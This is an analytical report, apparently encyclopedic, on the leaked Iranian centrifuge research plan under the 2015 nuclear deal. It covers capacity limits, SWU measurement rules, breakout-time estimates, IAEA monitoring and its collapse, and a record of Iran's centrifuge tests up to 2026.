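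The case for confidentiality rested mainly on ordinary IAEA practice. States tell the agency about their nuclear work on the understanding that it will not publish what they say. US energy secretary Ernest Moniz had defended this practice a year earlier, when critics asked about a different set of Iranian documents. He noted in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015) that the papers from the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear programme were still confidential after almost 25 years. Iran could also cite paragraph 74 of Annex I, under which the agency was to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The Iran Times (2016) reported that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA had invoked that duty in June 2016, a month before the leak.

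The Institute replied that nothing in the plan was more sensitive than what the parties had already published. The text it reproduced consists of machine numbers and dates, with no designs, suppliers or workshop locations, and much of it repeats Annex I. The Institute argued that including the plan in a confidential declaration did not make it sensitive, just as including the whole deal would not have made the deal confidential. The parties had also agreed to circulate the plan beyond the IAEA, which is unusual for such declarations. The Institute suspected that Iran had insisted on secrecy.

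The Institute had the better argument about the plan itself. Keeping the plan confidential mostly hid how fast Iran's enrichment capacity could grow after year 10, though confidentiality may well be essential for the rest of a state's declaration. The pace of that growth was a central question when Congress and the public debated the deal in 2015, and only members of Congress could see the answer. Senator Tom Cotton, a leading opponent of the deal, accused the administration of misleading the public, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Iran Nuclear Deal Continues to Unravel*.

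Iran protested to the IAEA. The Financial Tribune reported that Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's nuclear organisation, complained of a leak of "national secrets" and said such documents contained industrial, commercial and security data. He asked the agency to review how it gave experts access to them. Davenport (2016), in *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*, reports that the agency rejected any suggestion that it was the source. The six powers also had copies, so the leak could have come from several places.

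Iran's senior negotiators seemed untroubled by the leak. Zarif called the plan a "matter of pride", according to Fox News' *Iran's FM extolls country's ability to restore nuke program*. Salehi said the leak proved how clever Iran's negotiators had been, according to Azernews' *Iran not concerned over leaks of confidential nuclear information* (2016). Their reaction made sense in Iranian politics. Future UAE's *Secret Agreements* (2016) describes Rouhani's government using the leak to show what Iran had gained from the deal, while conservative rivals tried to play it down.

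### The stages of growth

The deal's main text provided for a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" after the first eight years, and the plan set numbers for it. The table counts years from Implementation Day, as Annex I does.

| Period | IR-6 and IR-8 production | Machines in use |
|---|---|---|
| Years 9 and 10 (January 2024 to January 2026) | Up to 200 of each a year, without rotors | 5,060 IR-1s; test groups of up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s from July 2024 |
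| Year 11 and first half of year 12 (January 2026 to July 2027) | Up to 200 complete machines of each a year | IR-2ms and IR-4s begin to replace IR-1s; test groups stay at up to 30 |
| Second half of year 12 and year 13 (July 2027 to January 2029) | Up to 200 complete machines of each a year | IR-2ms and IR-4s reach a total of 2,500 to 3,500; one cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and one of up to 84 IR-8s |

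By Annex I's count, the eleventh year began in January 2026, but many published accounts put the expansion a year later. The Associated Press wrote that Iran would start replacing its centrifuges in January 2027, Davenport also gave 2027, and the Institute placed the start of year 11 in that year. The later date seems to come from confusing the eleventh year with the end of eleven years. It would also leave a year in which neither the cap of 5,060 IR-1s, which expired after ten years, nor the plan governed Iran's capacity. Later sources use the earlier date. *Testimony of David Albright*, from June 2018, put the growth roughly seven and a half years away. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022), an analysis from a Washington group critical of the deal, gave January 2026.

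In years 9 and 10, Iran could build the stationary parts of the IR-6 and IR-8 but not the rotors. The machines could not enrich uranium without rotors, but Iran could open and test its factories before large-scale production began. The plan allowed this work only from the end of year 8, so the Institute inferred that Iran could not expand its manufacturing earlier. Many of the imports needed for it would have required approval through the procurement channel, the system for vetting Iran's purchases of nuclear-related goods. That channel was to end when Resolution 2231 expired, just before Iran could start making complete machines.

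From year 11, Iran had to store complete IR-6s and IR-8s above ground at Natanz, under continuous IAEA monitoring, until they were needed under the plan. At the full rate, it would have made 600 of each by the end of year 13, far more than the 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s needed for the two large cascades. The Institute estimated the capacity of each IR-6 at 6.5 SWU a year and each IR-8 at 13, which would give the surplus a capacity of about 9,600 SWU a year, nearly twice that of the 5,060 IR-1s. To prevent such a surplus, the plan required production to be "consistent" with the plan's needs, but Iran and the Institute interpreted that word differently.

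The two large cascades were lead cascades, each the first full-scale cascade of a new model. Iran would have learned more about reliability from them than from all the tests of the first ten years. Over eighteen months, 150 IR-6s could accumulate 225 machine-years of operation, compared with about 172 in the earlier test groups, and 84 IR-8s could accumulate 126, compared with about 109. Iran could start installing infrastructure for the IR-8 in the main plant from year 11, a year and a half before the first full IR-8 cascade could run.

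The IR-2m and IR-4 were to provide most of the new capacity. Iran already had about 1,160 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s in storage, which could together produce roughly 4,900 SWU a year by the Institute's figures. Iran could therefore have replaced nearly all the output of its IR-1 plant without building any new centrifuges. To reach the plan's full total, it would have needed about 2,000 more.

### Exchanging IR-1s for better machines

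When the parties wrote the plan, they could not know how well the IR-2m and IR-4 would perform ten years later. They therefore made the permitted number depend on the measured capacity of each machine:

- At 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500 machines.
- Between 3.6 and 5 SWU, the number fell in inverse proportion to capacity.
- At 5 SWU or more, Iran could install 2,500 machines.

Multiplying the number of machines by the capacity of each gives the total.

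| Measured capacity per machine (SWU per year) | Permitted machines | Total capacity (SWU per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 4.0 | about 3,125 | about 12,500 |
| 5.0 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6.0 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

Between 3.6 and 5 SWU per centrifuge, the rule caps total capacity at about 12,500 SWU. If Iran improved its centrifuges by a quarter, the number it could run would fall by a fifth, and the total would stay the same. Albright had objected to output limits in 2014 because Iran could change a plant's settings in a day. The plan partly avoided this problem by using measured output to set how many machines Iran could run, a number inspectors could check by counting.

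The Institute found a flaw in the plan, which was that the permitted number of centrifuges stopped falling once each machine exceeded 5 SWU a year, so any further improvement would have raised Iran's total capacity. With machines of 6 SWU, Iran would have had 15,000 SWU a year, a fifth more than intended. The IR-2m and IR-4 had achieved about 3.7 and 3.8 SWU in production cascades, so Iran would have needed a gain of about a third to reach 5 SWU. The Institute thought Iran could do this, with difficulty, by raising rotor speeds, which the deal did not restrict.

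The rule also gave Iran a reason to improve machines that performed below 3.6 SWU, because it could not install extra ones to compensate. Improving them to that level would not have pushed capacity above the intended ceiling. In 2021 the Institute estimated the IR-4 at only 3.3 SWU, so 3,500 of them would have provided 11,550 SWU.

Another clause in the plan might have closed the upper gap. Every eight months, the number of machines was to rise or fall with their measured performance "on a SWU equivalent basis". Applied strictly, the clause would have cut the allowance for machines of 6 SWU to about 2,080. But the example attached to the exchange rule gave 2,500 for any capacity of "5 or greater". The plan did not specify which provision took priority, and Iran would have had good reason to rely on the example.

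The rule also required Iran to give up newer machines equal in capacity to any IR-1s it kept running, so keeping 1,000 IR-1s would have meant having about 270 fewer IR-2ms. The plan measured separative work by the weight of the uranium alone, which removed the ambiguity about units that makes Iranian and outside figures so hard to compare. If the plan had used the weight of the uranium compound, a machine rated at 3.7 SWU would have been rated at about 5.4, and the same thresholds would have allowed Iran 2,500 machines instead of nearly 3,400.

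### Measuring performance

Paragraph 55 of Annex I required the parties to agree by Implementation Day on how to measure the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4, and they did so two days early. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) set the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year based on past experience, without a new test. That was at the top end of outside estimates, so each IR-1 counted for slightly more than it probably produced, which gave Iran a small extra reason to retire its IR-1s.

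Iran was to test the procedure first on a small IR-4 cascade in the six months before year 10, without reporting the results. The first measurement after this trial would come at the beginning of year 11, once Iran had installed a cascade of IR-2ms or IR-4s, and would determine how many more cascades Iran could add. Further measurements would follow every eight months until the end of year 13.

For each official measurement, the IAEA would choose a cascade at random. Iran would feed it natural uranium at a constant rate for nine hours to let the cascade settle, then collect everything that came out over the next three hours. Iran and the agency would both weigh the enriched and depleted uranium, and each would analyse half of the samples, the agency in its own laboratory. They could then use the weights and enrichment levels to calculate the separative work done in three hours, scale it up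 to a year and divide it by the number of machines. The procedure called for two sets of measurements on the same cascade, with each set covering the normal feed rate and rates 15 percent above and below it. The final score was the average of the two results at the normal rate. If Iran and the agency could not settle a difference between their figures, the agency would refer the matter to the Joint Commission.

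Iran had an incentive to score badly in these tests, because between 3.6 and 5 SWU a lower score let it install more machines. If centrifuges capable of 4.5 SWU scored only 3.6, Iran could install 3,500 of them and have 15,750 SWU a year, more than it would gain by openly building 6-SWU machines. The procedure made a deliberately low score harder to achieve, since inspectors had to check that every centrifuge in the cascade was running and Iran had to use the same arrangement as in production. The readings at higher and lower feed rates could also reveal that Iran had chosen an unfavourable normal rate.

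However, Iran declared the normal speed and feed rate, and the extra readings did not count toward the score. The agency could order a repeat if the data looked abnormal, but the procedure had no way to correct a score when a machine could do better at other settings. The deal ended before the first official measurement was due, so how much this would have mattered is unknown.

The procedure did not cover the IR-6 or the IR-8. The plan limited their lead cascades by number alone, so any improvement in either model would have added directly to Iran's capacity.

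### Breakout time by year 13

The Institute estimated that Iran's total capacity at the end of year 13 would be 14,567 SWU a year, made up of 12,500 from the IR-2ms and IR-4s, 975 from the 150 IR-6s and 1,092 from the 84 IR-8s. This was about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s, so the Institute divided the original breakout time of twelve months by three to get four months. A year earlier, before it had seen the plan, it had estimated six months based on conversations with US and European officials.

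The sum may be slightly too high. The plan described the growth in installed capacity as "including the capacity of full-scale lead cascades", which could mean that the IR-6s and IR-8s counted towards the 12,500 SWU. In that case the same method gives a breakout time of four to five months. The estimate also assumes that the plan succeeded, but the Institute acknowledged that the new centrifuges might perform poorly, or that Iran might give up on an uneconomic programme and buy its enriched uranium abroad.

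The Associated Press calculated that the new machines would cut breakout time to six months or less. Toner answered that breakout time "does not go off a cliff" and denied that it would fall to six months by year 11, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The plan supports his claim about year 11, since it called for roughly linear growth of about 2,500 SWU a year. By the Institute's method, breakout time would have been about eight months at the end of year 11 and six at the end of year 12, or five if the lead cascades were already running and counted separately. The gradual decline Toner described is therefore compatible with the Institute's estimate of four months, which was for the end of year 13.

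US officials could also reply that they had never promised more than ten years. In the White House's *The Final Deal*, a background briefing from July 2015, an official described a one-year breakout time for ten years as the president's minimum requirement. President Barack Obama had been less consistent. In an April 2015 interview with NPR, he spoke of assurances that breakout would take at least a year for "13, 14, 15 years", as Misztal and Ruhe quote him. But he also told the same interviewer that by those years the breakout time might have shrunk "almost down to zero". In August he said that after fifteen years it would return to roughly what it was at the time of the deal, "a matter of months", according to TheBlaze's *Obama After Deal Expires Iran Could Be a Matter of Months* (2015). The leaked figures fit his August answer best.

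Some outside estimates of breakout time were much shorter than the Institute's. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, written before the leak, put it at about ten weeks from year 13. Without the plan, the Center had to guess when the IR-6 and IR-8 would start enriching. It counted 200 machines of each model a year as added capacity equivalent to 4,400 IR-1s. The plan allowed Iran to operate only one full cascade of each model by year 13, so ten weeks is too short unless Iran also took many machines out of storage.

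After the leak, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, wrote in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* that the plan would reduce breakout time to "a few weeks or less". His brief includes no calculation for this estimate. It discusses an Iranian goal of 100,000 SWU a year, and simple scaling gives a breakout time of a little under three weeks at that capacity. But that capacity is about seven times what Iran would have had under the plan by year 13.

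Others expected little change before the limits on uranium stocks expired. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* predicted that breakout time would probably narrow only after 2030. It argued that 60 to 70 percent of the work of making bomb material is in enriching natural uranium to about 4 percent, so a stock limited to 300 kilograms would hold Iran back. After the leak, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also relied on the continuing limits. But the original twelve-month estimate already assumed a stock of 300 kilograms, so tripling capacity with the same stock would still make breakout much faster. The stock limit did keep breakout time from falling further. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that breakout would take less than three weeks by the end of year 16, when Iran could have both the new machines and a large stock of enriched uranium.

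### What was unlimited after year 13

The plan ended with year 13, two years before the limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment level expired. The Institute could find no limit on how many IR-2ms and IR-4s Iran could install after year 13, and there was apparently none on the IR-5, IR-6s or IR-7. Moniz confirmed to the Associated Press that Iran would be free to install any number of advanced centrifuges. The Institute believed that the limit of 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year still applied in years 14 and 15, because it appeared in Annex I. Iran had left the rule for those years out of its plan, and the Institute did not know why.

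Iran had announced very large ambitions for this period. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had asked the government to plan for 190,000 SWU within fifteen years, which Chin and Lincy calculated would be enough to make material for about 47 bombs a year. Heinonen calculated that 100,000 SWU a year would require 20,000 to 25,000 IR-2ms, or 7,000 to 10,000 IR-8s. At 200 a year, Iran would have needed at least 35 years to build that many IR-8s, so it could have expanded quickly only with the older models.

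During years 14 and 15, Iran could have installed such a plant but could hardly have used it to add to its own stockpile. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that 5,060 IR-1s could make 1,500 to 2,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a year. At the same output per SWU, a 100,000-SWU plant would have reached the 300-kilogram limit in three or four days, after which Iran would have had to stop, dilute the product or sell it abroad.

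## How the limits were monitored and where they were unclear

The IAEA monitored the limits on research by tracking individual centrifuges and their most important parts from the workshop to the test hall or storeroom. Inspectors could count machines and rotors accurately, but some limits depended on words the parties had not defined, such as "roughly" and "intermediate", so inspectors could not determine from a count alone what those limits allowed.

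### From the workshop to the storeroom

Monitoring began with rotor tubes and the bellows that connect them in models with more than one tube. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so a country can't run more centrifuges than it has rotors. Under paragraphs 79 and 80 of Annex I (available on the EEAS website), Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside existing centrifuges, and then reported every change. Inspectors checked the inventory by counting and numbering the parts. Iran also had to declare every place where it made these parts and the main equipment it used, which the IAEA could monitor continuously.

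These measures were to last 20 years, until January 2036. Most of the research limits were to expire ten years earlier. During those last ten years, the agency would still have known how many rotors Iran had, but Iran could have tested almost any centrifuge.

Paragraph 61 allowed Iran to make centrifuges, rotors and other components only "to meet the enrichment and enrichment R&D requirements" of Annex I. This rule came with no production figure for the IR-6 or IR-8 until the end of year 8.

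Paragraphs 71 and 72 kept all enrichment work at Natanz for fifteen years and guaranteed inspectors daily access there. At the pilot plant, inspectors could see which centrifuge models Iran had installed, how many, and which were connected to a supply of uranium gas.

Paragraph 70 kept the machines in storage under continuous monitoring for fifteen years, and Iran could take one out only to replace a failed or damaged machine, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA's quarterly report of 31 May 2019, records that Iran withdrew 52 IR-1s from storage as replacements that quarter and took two IR-1 rotors to a declared factory to test them for work on stable isotopes. Electronic seals sent their status to inspectors. The agency put the cost of all its monitoring under the deal and the Additional Protocol at €9.2 million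 a year.

The agency's yearly comparison of Iran's work with the R&D plan was the only check on the detailed testing schedule.

Iran's imports of sensitive nuclear-related goods went through the procurement channel. A company that wanted to sell Iran such goods applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the Procurement Working Group, a body under the Joint Commission. According to *Iran's Nuclear Veil* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2017), the group advised the UN Security Council, which made the final decision. By December 2016, governments had submitted five proposals. Three had been approved and two were still under review. The public did not learn what the goods were or who would use them.

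These rules applied to sellers, which was their weak point. Iran could ask any supplier for anything without telling the Joint Commission, as Albright (2017) told a congressional subcommittee in *Assessing the Iran Deal*. He cited two requests that a supplier's government had detected and made clear it would refuse, and he feared that Iran would keep asking until it found a country with laxer controls. If Iran obtained goods without approval, the deal had no procedure for making it return them.

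### What inspectors could not count

The deal did not restrict computer simulation, so the IAEA had nothing to verify there. The agency also had no way to measure what Iran's engineers learned from their tests. Inspectors could confirm that ten IR-6s were running on uranium, but not whether the engineers had learned why the previous ten broke. If Iran exceeded the limit on machines, it could remove the extra ones, but it would keep any knowledge it had gained from running them.

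The inventory covered rotor tubes and bellows but not the many other components of a centrifuge. Albright (2017), in *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits*, warned that Iran might be making these in large numbers, which would let it expand faster if it left the deal. Paragraph 61 applied to all components, so a surplus would have been a violation, but the agency had no routine way of finding it.

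A factory has to run mechanical checks on new rotors before using them, and those checks can also teach engineers something about the design. Annex I did not mention this kind of quality assurance or define when a factory check became a test. In *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017), Albright's institute reported allegations it had heard that Iran was using permitted "quality assurance" at Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge workshop in Tehran, to run more mechanical tests than the deal allowed. It presented these only as allegations and gave no number of tests.

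They also wrote that Iran had used an IR-6 for stable isotope work at Kalaye Electric after the parties concluded the deal but before Implementation Day. Annex I allowed such work only with IR-1s, though most of its limits had not yet taken effect.

Counting material and equipment could not rule out a secret plant, but it made one harder to build. Because uranium mines, stored centrifuges and rotor workshops were all monitored, Iran could not divert material or parts from any of them without a high risk of quick detection. Blanc and Acton argued in *The Trump Administration and the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017) that Iran would therefore probably need several new secret facilities instead of one, and that each would add to the risk of discovery.

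### Whether Iran made too many rotors

From 2016, the Institute for Science and International Security accused Iran of making more advanced centrifuges and parts than its small test programme needed. The dispute became public in the spring of 2017, after Salehi said that Iran could start mass-producing advanced centrifuges at short notice. *Is Iran Mass Producing Advanced Gas Centrifuge Components?* (Albright and Heinonen, 2017) argued that if this was true, Iran could already have stockpiled many components. Albright and Heinonen revised the report a day later because the Iranian press had mistranslated Salehi's remarks. The corrected version still treated his claim as a warning, but a claim that Iran could mass-produce centrifuges is weak evidence that it was doing so.

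The number of IR-8s was better evidence. Iran had built eight by August 2017, according to Albright. At that stage it could test one with uranium and two more mechanically, so it had no immediate use for the other five. The R&D plan gave Iran no permission to keep spare IR-6s or IR-8s. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Sixth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, added that Iran had made significantly more rotor tubes and bellows than its working machines used, and that there were questions about whether it had made some of them outside the declared workshops. They gave no figures for the surplus parts, and the IAEA did not mention the matter in its reports.

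In 2017, a State Department official interpreted the rule strictly, telling the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that Iran's production had to be consistent with the small scale of the permitted research. But President Donald Trump's administration did not accuse Iran of a serious breach on these grounds. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017) notes that when Trump refused to certify the deal to Congress in October 2017, his formal reason was that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up.

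By then, breakages had removed most of the surplus. Albright reported in September that all but one of the IR-8s had broken, along with many IR-6s, and called the result "accidental compliance". He warned that Iran could replace them within weeks or months and might cite the breakages as a reason to build many more.

Richard Nephew, a former member of the US negotiating team, replied in the Arms Control Association's *Grasping at Straws* that American officials had expected the new machines to fail often. It therefore mattered less that Iran had eight IR-8s when it could run only one on uranium. He said the negotiators had planned for such failures by making it harder for Iran to learn from them and fix their causes. He accepted that Iran could use the machines it had to improve its manufacturing, but considered this a known and limited risk.

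Nephew had the better case on the eight IR-8s. If seven out of eight machines break, keeping one running does require spares. But his argument would also justify a much larger stock, because Annex I did not define how many spares counted as a need. The negotiators had solved this problem for the IR-1 by letting Iran make new machines no faster than existing ones broke, and only to keep up to 500 spares. With a similar rule for the IR-6 and IR-8, the parties could have calculated how many spares Iran was allowed to make without arguing about its intentions.

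Paragraph 61 also limited production but not production capacity. In July 2018, two months after the United States left the deal, Salehi announced a factory able to make rotors for up to 60 IR-6s a day, according to Reuters' *Iran Builds New Centrifuge Rotor Factory* (2018). At that rate, Iran could have made the 200 rotors it was allowed each year after year 10 in less than four days. Salehi maintained that the factory did not violate the deal, and paragraph 61 did not forbid Iran to build a factory far larger than it needed, as long as it did not use the extra capacity.

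On a short-notice visit to Natanz, inspectors had found a smaller example of such preparation, a new workshop for assembling advanced rotors, with much of its equipment still in boxes. Albright and Stricker considered it consistent with the deal but worth watching.

### How many machines are "roughly 10"

Another argument in 2017 was about how many IR-6s Iran could test together. The R&D plan allowed "roughly 10" at that stage, and Iran ran more. Albright put the number at 15 in April and 13 to 15 in September, while Blanc and Acton cited public reports of up to 13.

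The other parties did not agree at first on what "roughly" meant. Some proposed a limit of 11 centrifuges, and others thought the word might allow up to 13. The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom eventually settled on 11. Iran did not accept this interpretation but reduced its cascade to comply with it.

Albright saw the episode as part of a pattern of small-scale cheating, though he conceded that the known violations in centrifuge research were "not that significant". Blanc and Acton saw it as evidence that the system worked, because Iran had tried a generous reading of a vague word and then backed down. They added that running 13 machines for a short time would not have advanced Iran's research much. Both views fit the facts. The outcome also depended on the United States and the three European governments taking a common position inside the Joint Commission, which was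 no longer possible after the United States left.

### How much the IAEA published

Outsiders could hardly judge these disputes because the IAEA published much less about Iran's centrifuge research after Implementation Day than before it. Earlier reports had often run to more than 20 pages. The first one under the deal had seven. Lincy and Milhollin compared the contents:

| | Before Implementation Day | After Implementation Day |
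|---|---|---|
| Models tested with uranium | Listed | Not listed |
| Number of each model and size of cascades | Given | Not given |
| Amount of uranium fed into advanced machines | Given | Not given |
| Overall finding | None in this form | Enrichment in line with the long-term plan |

The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, explained that the earlier reports were based on UN resolutions that no longer applied, and that the new ones had a different legal basis. Lincy and Milhollin answered that Resolution 2231 asked the agency for regular updates but did not restrict their content. Albright and Stricker called the reports too sparse for anyone to conclude that Iran was fully complying. They also stressed that the agency never declared Iran compliant, because that judgement belonged to the Joint Commission and its member governments.

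According to Blanc and Acton, the IAEA gave the deal's participants monitoring information that it did not publish. The sparse public reports therefore did not stop the parties from enforcing the limits, but everyone else had to rely on leaks. Most of the figures in the disputes over rotors and IR-6s reached the public through Albright's institute, which did not name its sources.

The Joint Commission's work was confidential unless it decided otherwise. Lincy and Milhollin noted that it could have approved a new centrifuge prototype without the public knowing. It became more open in December 2016, when it released eight documents through the IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016), followed by a ninth in January 2017. These included decisions exempting Iran from some of the deal's limits on uranium and equipment. The IAEA's reports also improved for a time. In February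 2017 the agency reported the date when Iran first fed uranium into an IR-8, but by June Albright and Stricker were complaining that the data had become more limited again.

### The 33 IR-6s of 2019

The IAEA's reports were so brief and repetitive that readers paid close attention to any change in wording. For years, the agency had written that Iran used centrifuges for enrichment research "within the limits defined in the JCPOA". On 31 May 2019 it wrote instead that Iran had used centrifuges "specified in the JCPOA". *UN atomic watchdog raises questions of Iran's centrifuge use* (2019), an Associated Press story carried by CFJC Today, pointed out the change. The IAEA was still confirming that Iran used permitted models, but no longer that it kept to the permitted number.

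The reason, given in a footnote, was that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s and tested up to 10 of them with uranium, and that technical discussions about the model were "ongoing". The footnote also listed up to 11 IR-4s (the single machine and the cascade of ten that Annex I allowed), one IR-5 and one IR-8, all within the limits. Salehi had announced in April that Iran was installing a chain of 20 IR-6s, which accounts for most of the 33. A senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the new machines were not receiving uranium and that their feed line was under an IAEA seal.

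On 11 June the US ambassador to the IAEA, Jackie Wolcott, told the agency's board that Iran was "now reported to be in clear violation of the deal". She pointed to the missing phrase about limits. Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, called the American remarks irresponsible, and European diplomats spoke of a "gray area", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses Iran Prematurely of Violating Nuclear Deal*. An official from one of the remaining parties told Davenport (2019, *Iran Moves Toward Breaching Nuclear Limits*) that Iran was "pushing the limits" but had probably not committed a violation, and that only the Joint Commission could resolve the question. The commission had not ruled, and its next meeting was due on 28 June. The United States had given up its seat when it left the deal, so it could not bring a complaint there.

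The wording of the agency's report did not support either side as clearly as each suggested. Davenport wrote that the agency had dropped its usual statement about the R&D plan, but the report still said that Iran had conducted its "enrichment activities" in line with the plan. That statement did not establish that Iran had fully complied, because paragraph 52 required the agency to check both enrichment and enrichment research, and the statement mentioned only enrichment.

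Paragraph 37 of Annex I of the deal let Iran test the IR-6 in "intermediate cascades" before July 2024 but did not define the term. The Associated Press story left out these cascades and reported that Iran could test only single IR-6s until 2024. Under that reading, even the ten working machines would have been a violation. The leaked plan did not allow roughly 20 machines until about April 2020, but its numbers applied to testing with uranium, and Iran was testing only 10. Neither the deal nor the leaked plan set a date for installing the next group, as the Arms Control Association and Davenport both observed.

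Iran could argue that a cascade due to start in April 2020 had to be installed before then, and that a machine with a sealed feed line was not being tested. The plan allowed no time for installation, so if early installation was prohibited, Iran would have had to connect 20 machines and start testing them on the same day.

The United States could have made a stronger argument from paragraphs 41 and 31 than from the missing phrase. Paragraph 41 required Iran to remove all centrifuges from the pilot plant "except those needed for testing" and one disabled IR-1 cascade. Paragraph 31 allowed Iran to install machines only "for the activities specified" in the deal. Twenty machines that Iran could not use for almost a year are hard to describe as needed for testing, and 33 machines is more than the 30 that Iran could test together even in 2024. However, paragraph 41 described how Iran was to adapt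 the plant at the start of the deal, and it is unclear whether it also governed what Iran could bring in later. Paragraph 31 set no deadline for starting the permitted activity after installation.

On balance, the texts supported the American position more than the phrase "gray area" implies, but they did not establish a clear violation. The installation certainly conflicted with the purpose of the testing schedule, which was to make Iran wait, but its immediate effect on breakout time was negligible. Even if Iran had removed the seal and used all 20 new machines for production, they would have added about 130 SWU a year by the Institute's 2016 estimate, less than 3 percent of the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s. The meaning of "intermediate cascade" stopped mattering in September 2019, when Iran openly abandoned the research limits.

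### How the monitoring ended

Inspectors kept their access after Iran began breaching the limits, so the IAEA could still report what Iran was building. That changed on 23 February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring measures. Cameras continued to record at the centrifuge workshops, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions.

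In June 2021, an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran then removed the IAEA's cameras there and did not allow replacements until it reached an agreement with the agency in December. As a result, there was no footage from those months for Iran to hand over later.

In June 2022, Iran ordered the removal of all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had therefore lost "continuity of knowledge" about the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that this knowledge could not be restored.

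The loss is permanent because the inventory was a running total. Inspectors started with a known stock, added each new part, subtracted each broken one, and could compare the result with what they found. Once Iran had made parts for months without inspectors recording them, the agency no longer knew what the total should be. If inspectors return, they can count the rotors Iran shows them, but they cannot tell from that count whether there are others. Iran's production records might narrow the uncertainty, though the agency would have little independent evidence to check them against.

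After the bombing of June 2025, inspectors also could no longer monitor the centrifuges in the enrichment plants. PBS reported that the IAEA could not verify in February 2026 whether Iran had suspended all enrichment-related activities. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* noted that some centrifuges probably survived the attacks. The IAEA has no complete list of the machines and rotors Iran had before the attacks, so it cannot work out how many are missing.

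## What Iran tested and built, 2008 to 2026

The IAEA's quarterly reports are the best record of Iran's centrifuge tests. They give numbers for each model up to 2015 and again from September 2019 to May 2025, but contain little about the years when the deal's limits applied. They also cover tests with uranium much better than mechanical tests. Inspectors could check mechanical testing only under the deal, and the IAEA reported that by May 2025 they had been unable to do so for more than four years.

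In *Beyond the IR-1*, Voûte and Lincy (2021) collected most of the table's dates up to 2021 from the agency's reports. "By" marks the date of a count or report, so Iran may have reached that stage earlier. "None" means that neither their study nor the agency's May 2025 report lists such a test or use.

| Model | Single machine with uranium | Small or intermediate cascade | Full cascade installed | First production use |
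|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | By 2003 | February 2006 | March 2006 | February 2007 |
| IR-2 | Early 2008 | By May 2009 | None | None |
| IR-3 | Early 2008 | By May 2009 | None | None |
| IR-2m | Early 2009 | 2009 | October 2011 | November 2020 |
| IR-4 | Early 2009 | 2009 | By August 2013 | April 2021 |
| IR-5 | Between August 2013 and January 2014 | By May 2025 | None | None |
| IR-6 | By February 2013 | By August 2013 | By August 2021 | April 2021 |
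| IR-6s | By February 2013 | By May 2025 | None | None |
| IR-7 | By May 2025 | None | None | None |
| IR-8 | January 2017 | None | None | None |
| IR-8s and IR-8B | From late 2019 | None | None | None |
| IR-9 | By February 2021 | None | None | None |

### Before the limits

Iran's first attempts to improve on the IR-1 were the IR-2 and IR-3, two experimental models that ran at relatively low speeds. Iran began testing them in early 2008 and had ten of each running together by the spring of 2009, but did not develop either further. By then it had two faster models, the IR-2m and the IR-4.

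Iran fed uranium gas into single IR-2m and IR-4 machines between 15 January and 23 May 2009, according to the IAEA (2009). Voûte and Lincy date the first small cascades of both models to the same months, but the IAEA listed only single machines for that period, so the cascades probably came a little later that year. The IAEA (2010) found that Iran was testing 20 machines of each model together by May 2010.

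Iran completed a full test cascade of 164 IR-2m centrifuges in the pilot plant in October 2011, less than three years after the first single-machine tests. The IR-4 took more than four years to reach the same stage. Voûte and Lincy date the full IR-4 cascade to November 2013, but inspectors had already counted 164 machines there on 12 August, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013).

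In early 2013, Iran also started installing IR-2m machines in the main plant at Natanz. By 24 August it had installed 1,008 of them in six cascades and had prepared the floor and pipework for twelve more. It had not fed uranium into any of them, and told the agency that it would first use the six cascades to test performance. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that each machine could provide 3.7 SWU a year. At that rate, the six cascades could have provided about 3,700 SWU a year, roughly three quarters of the capacity the deal later allowed, and all eighteen could have provided about 11,200.

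The interim deal of November 2013 stopped this expansion. The IAEA (2014) confirmed the following February that Iran had installed no more IR-2m machines. Iran therefore entered the negotiations with about a thousand advanced centrifuges in place in a production hall and ready to run once supplied with uranium.

Iran showed an early version of the IR-6 in public in April 2010, but did not tell the IAEA until February 2012 that it planned to install single machines in the pilot plant. A year later it was feeding them uranium from time to time. By August 2013 it was also testing the IR-6 in small cascades, and had installed 12 IR-6 machines and eight of the smaller IR-6s model. A single IR-5 in the same line had not yet received uranium. Iran must have fed it soon afterwards, since US officials told reporters in January 2014 that the IR-5 was among the models already tested.

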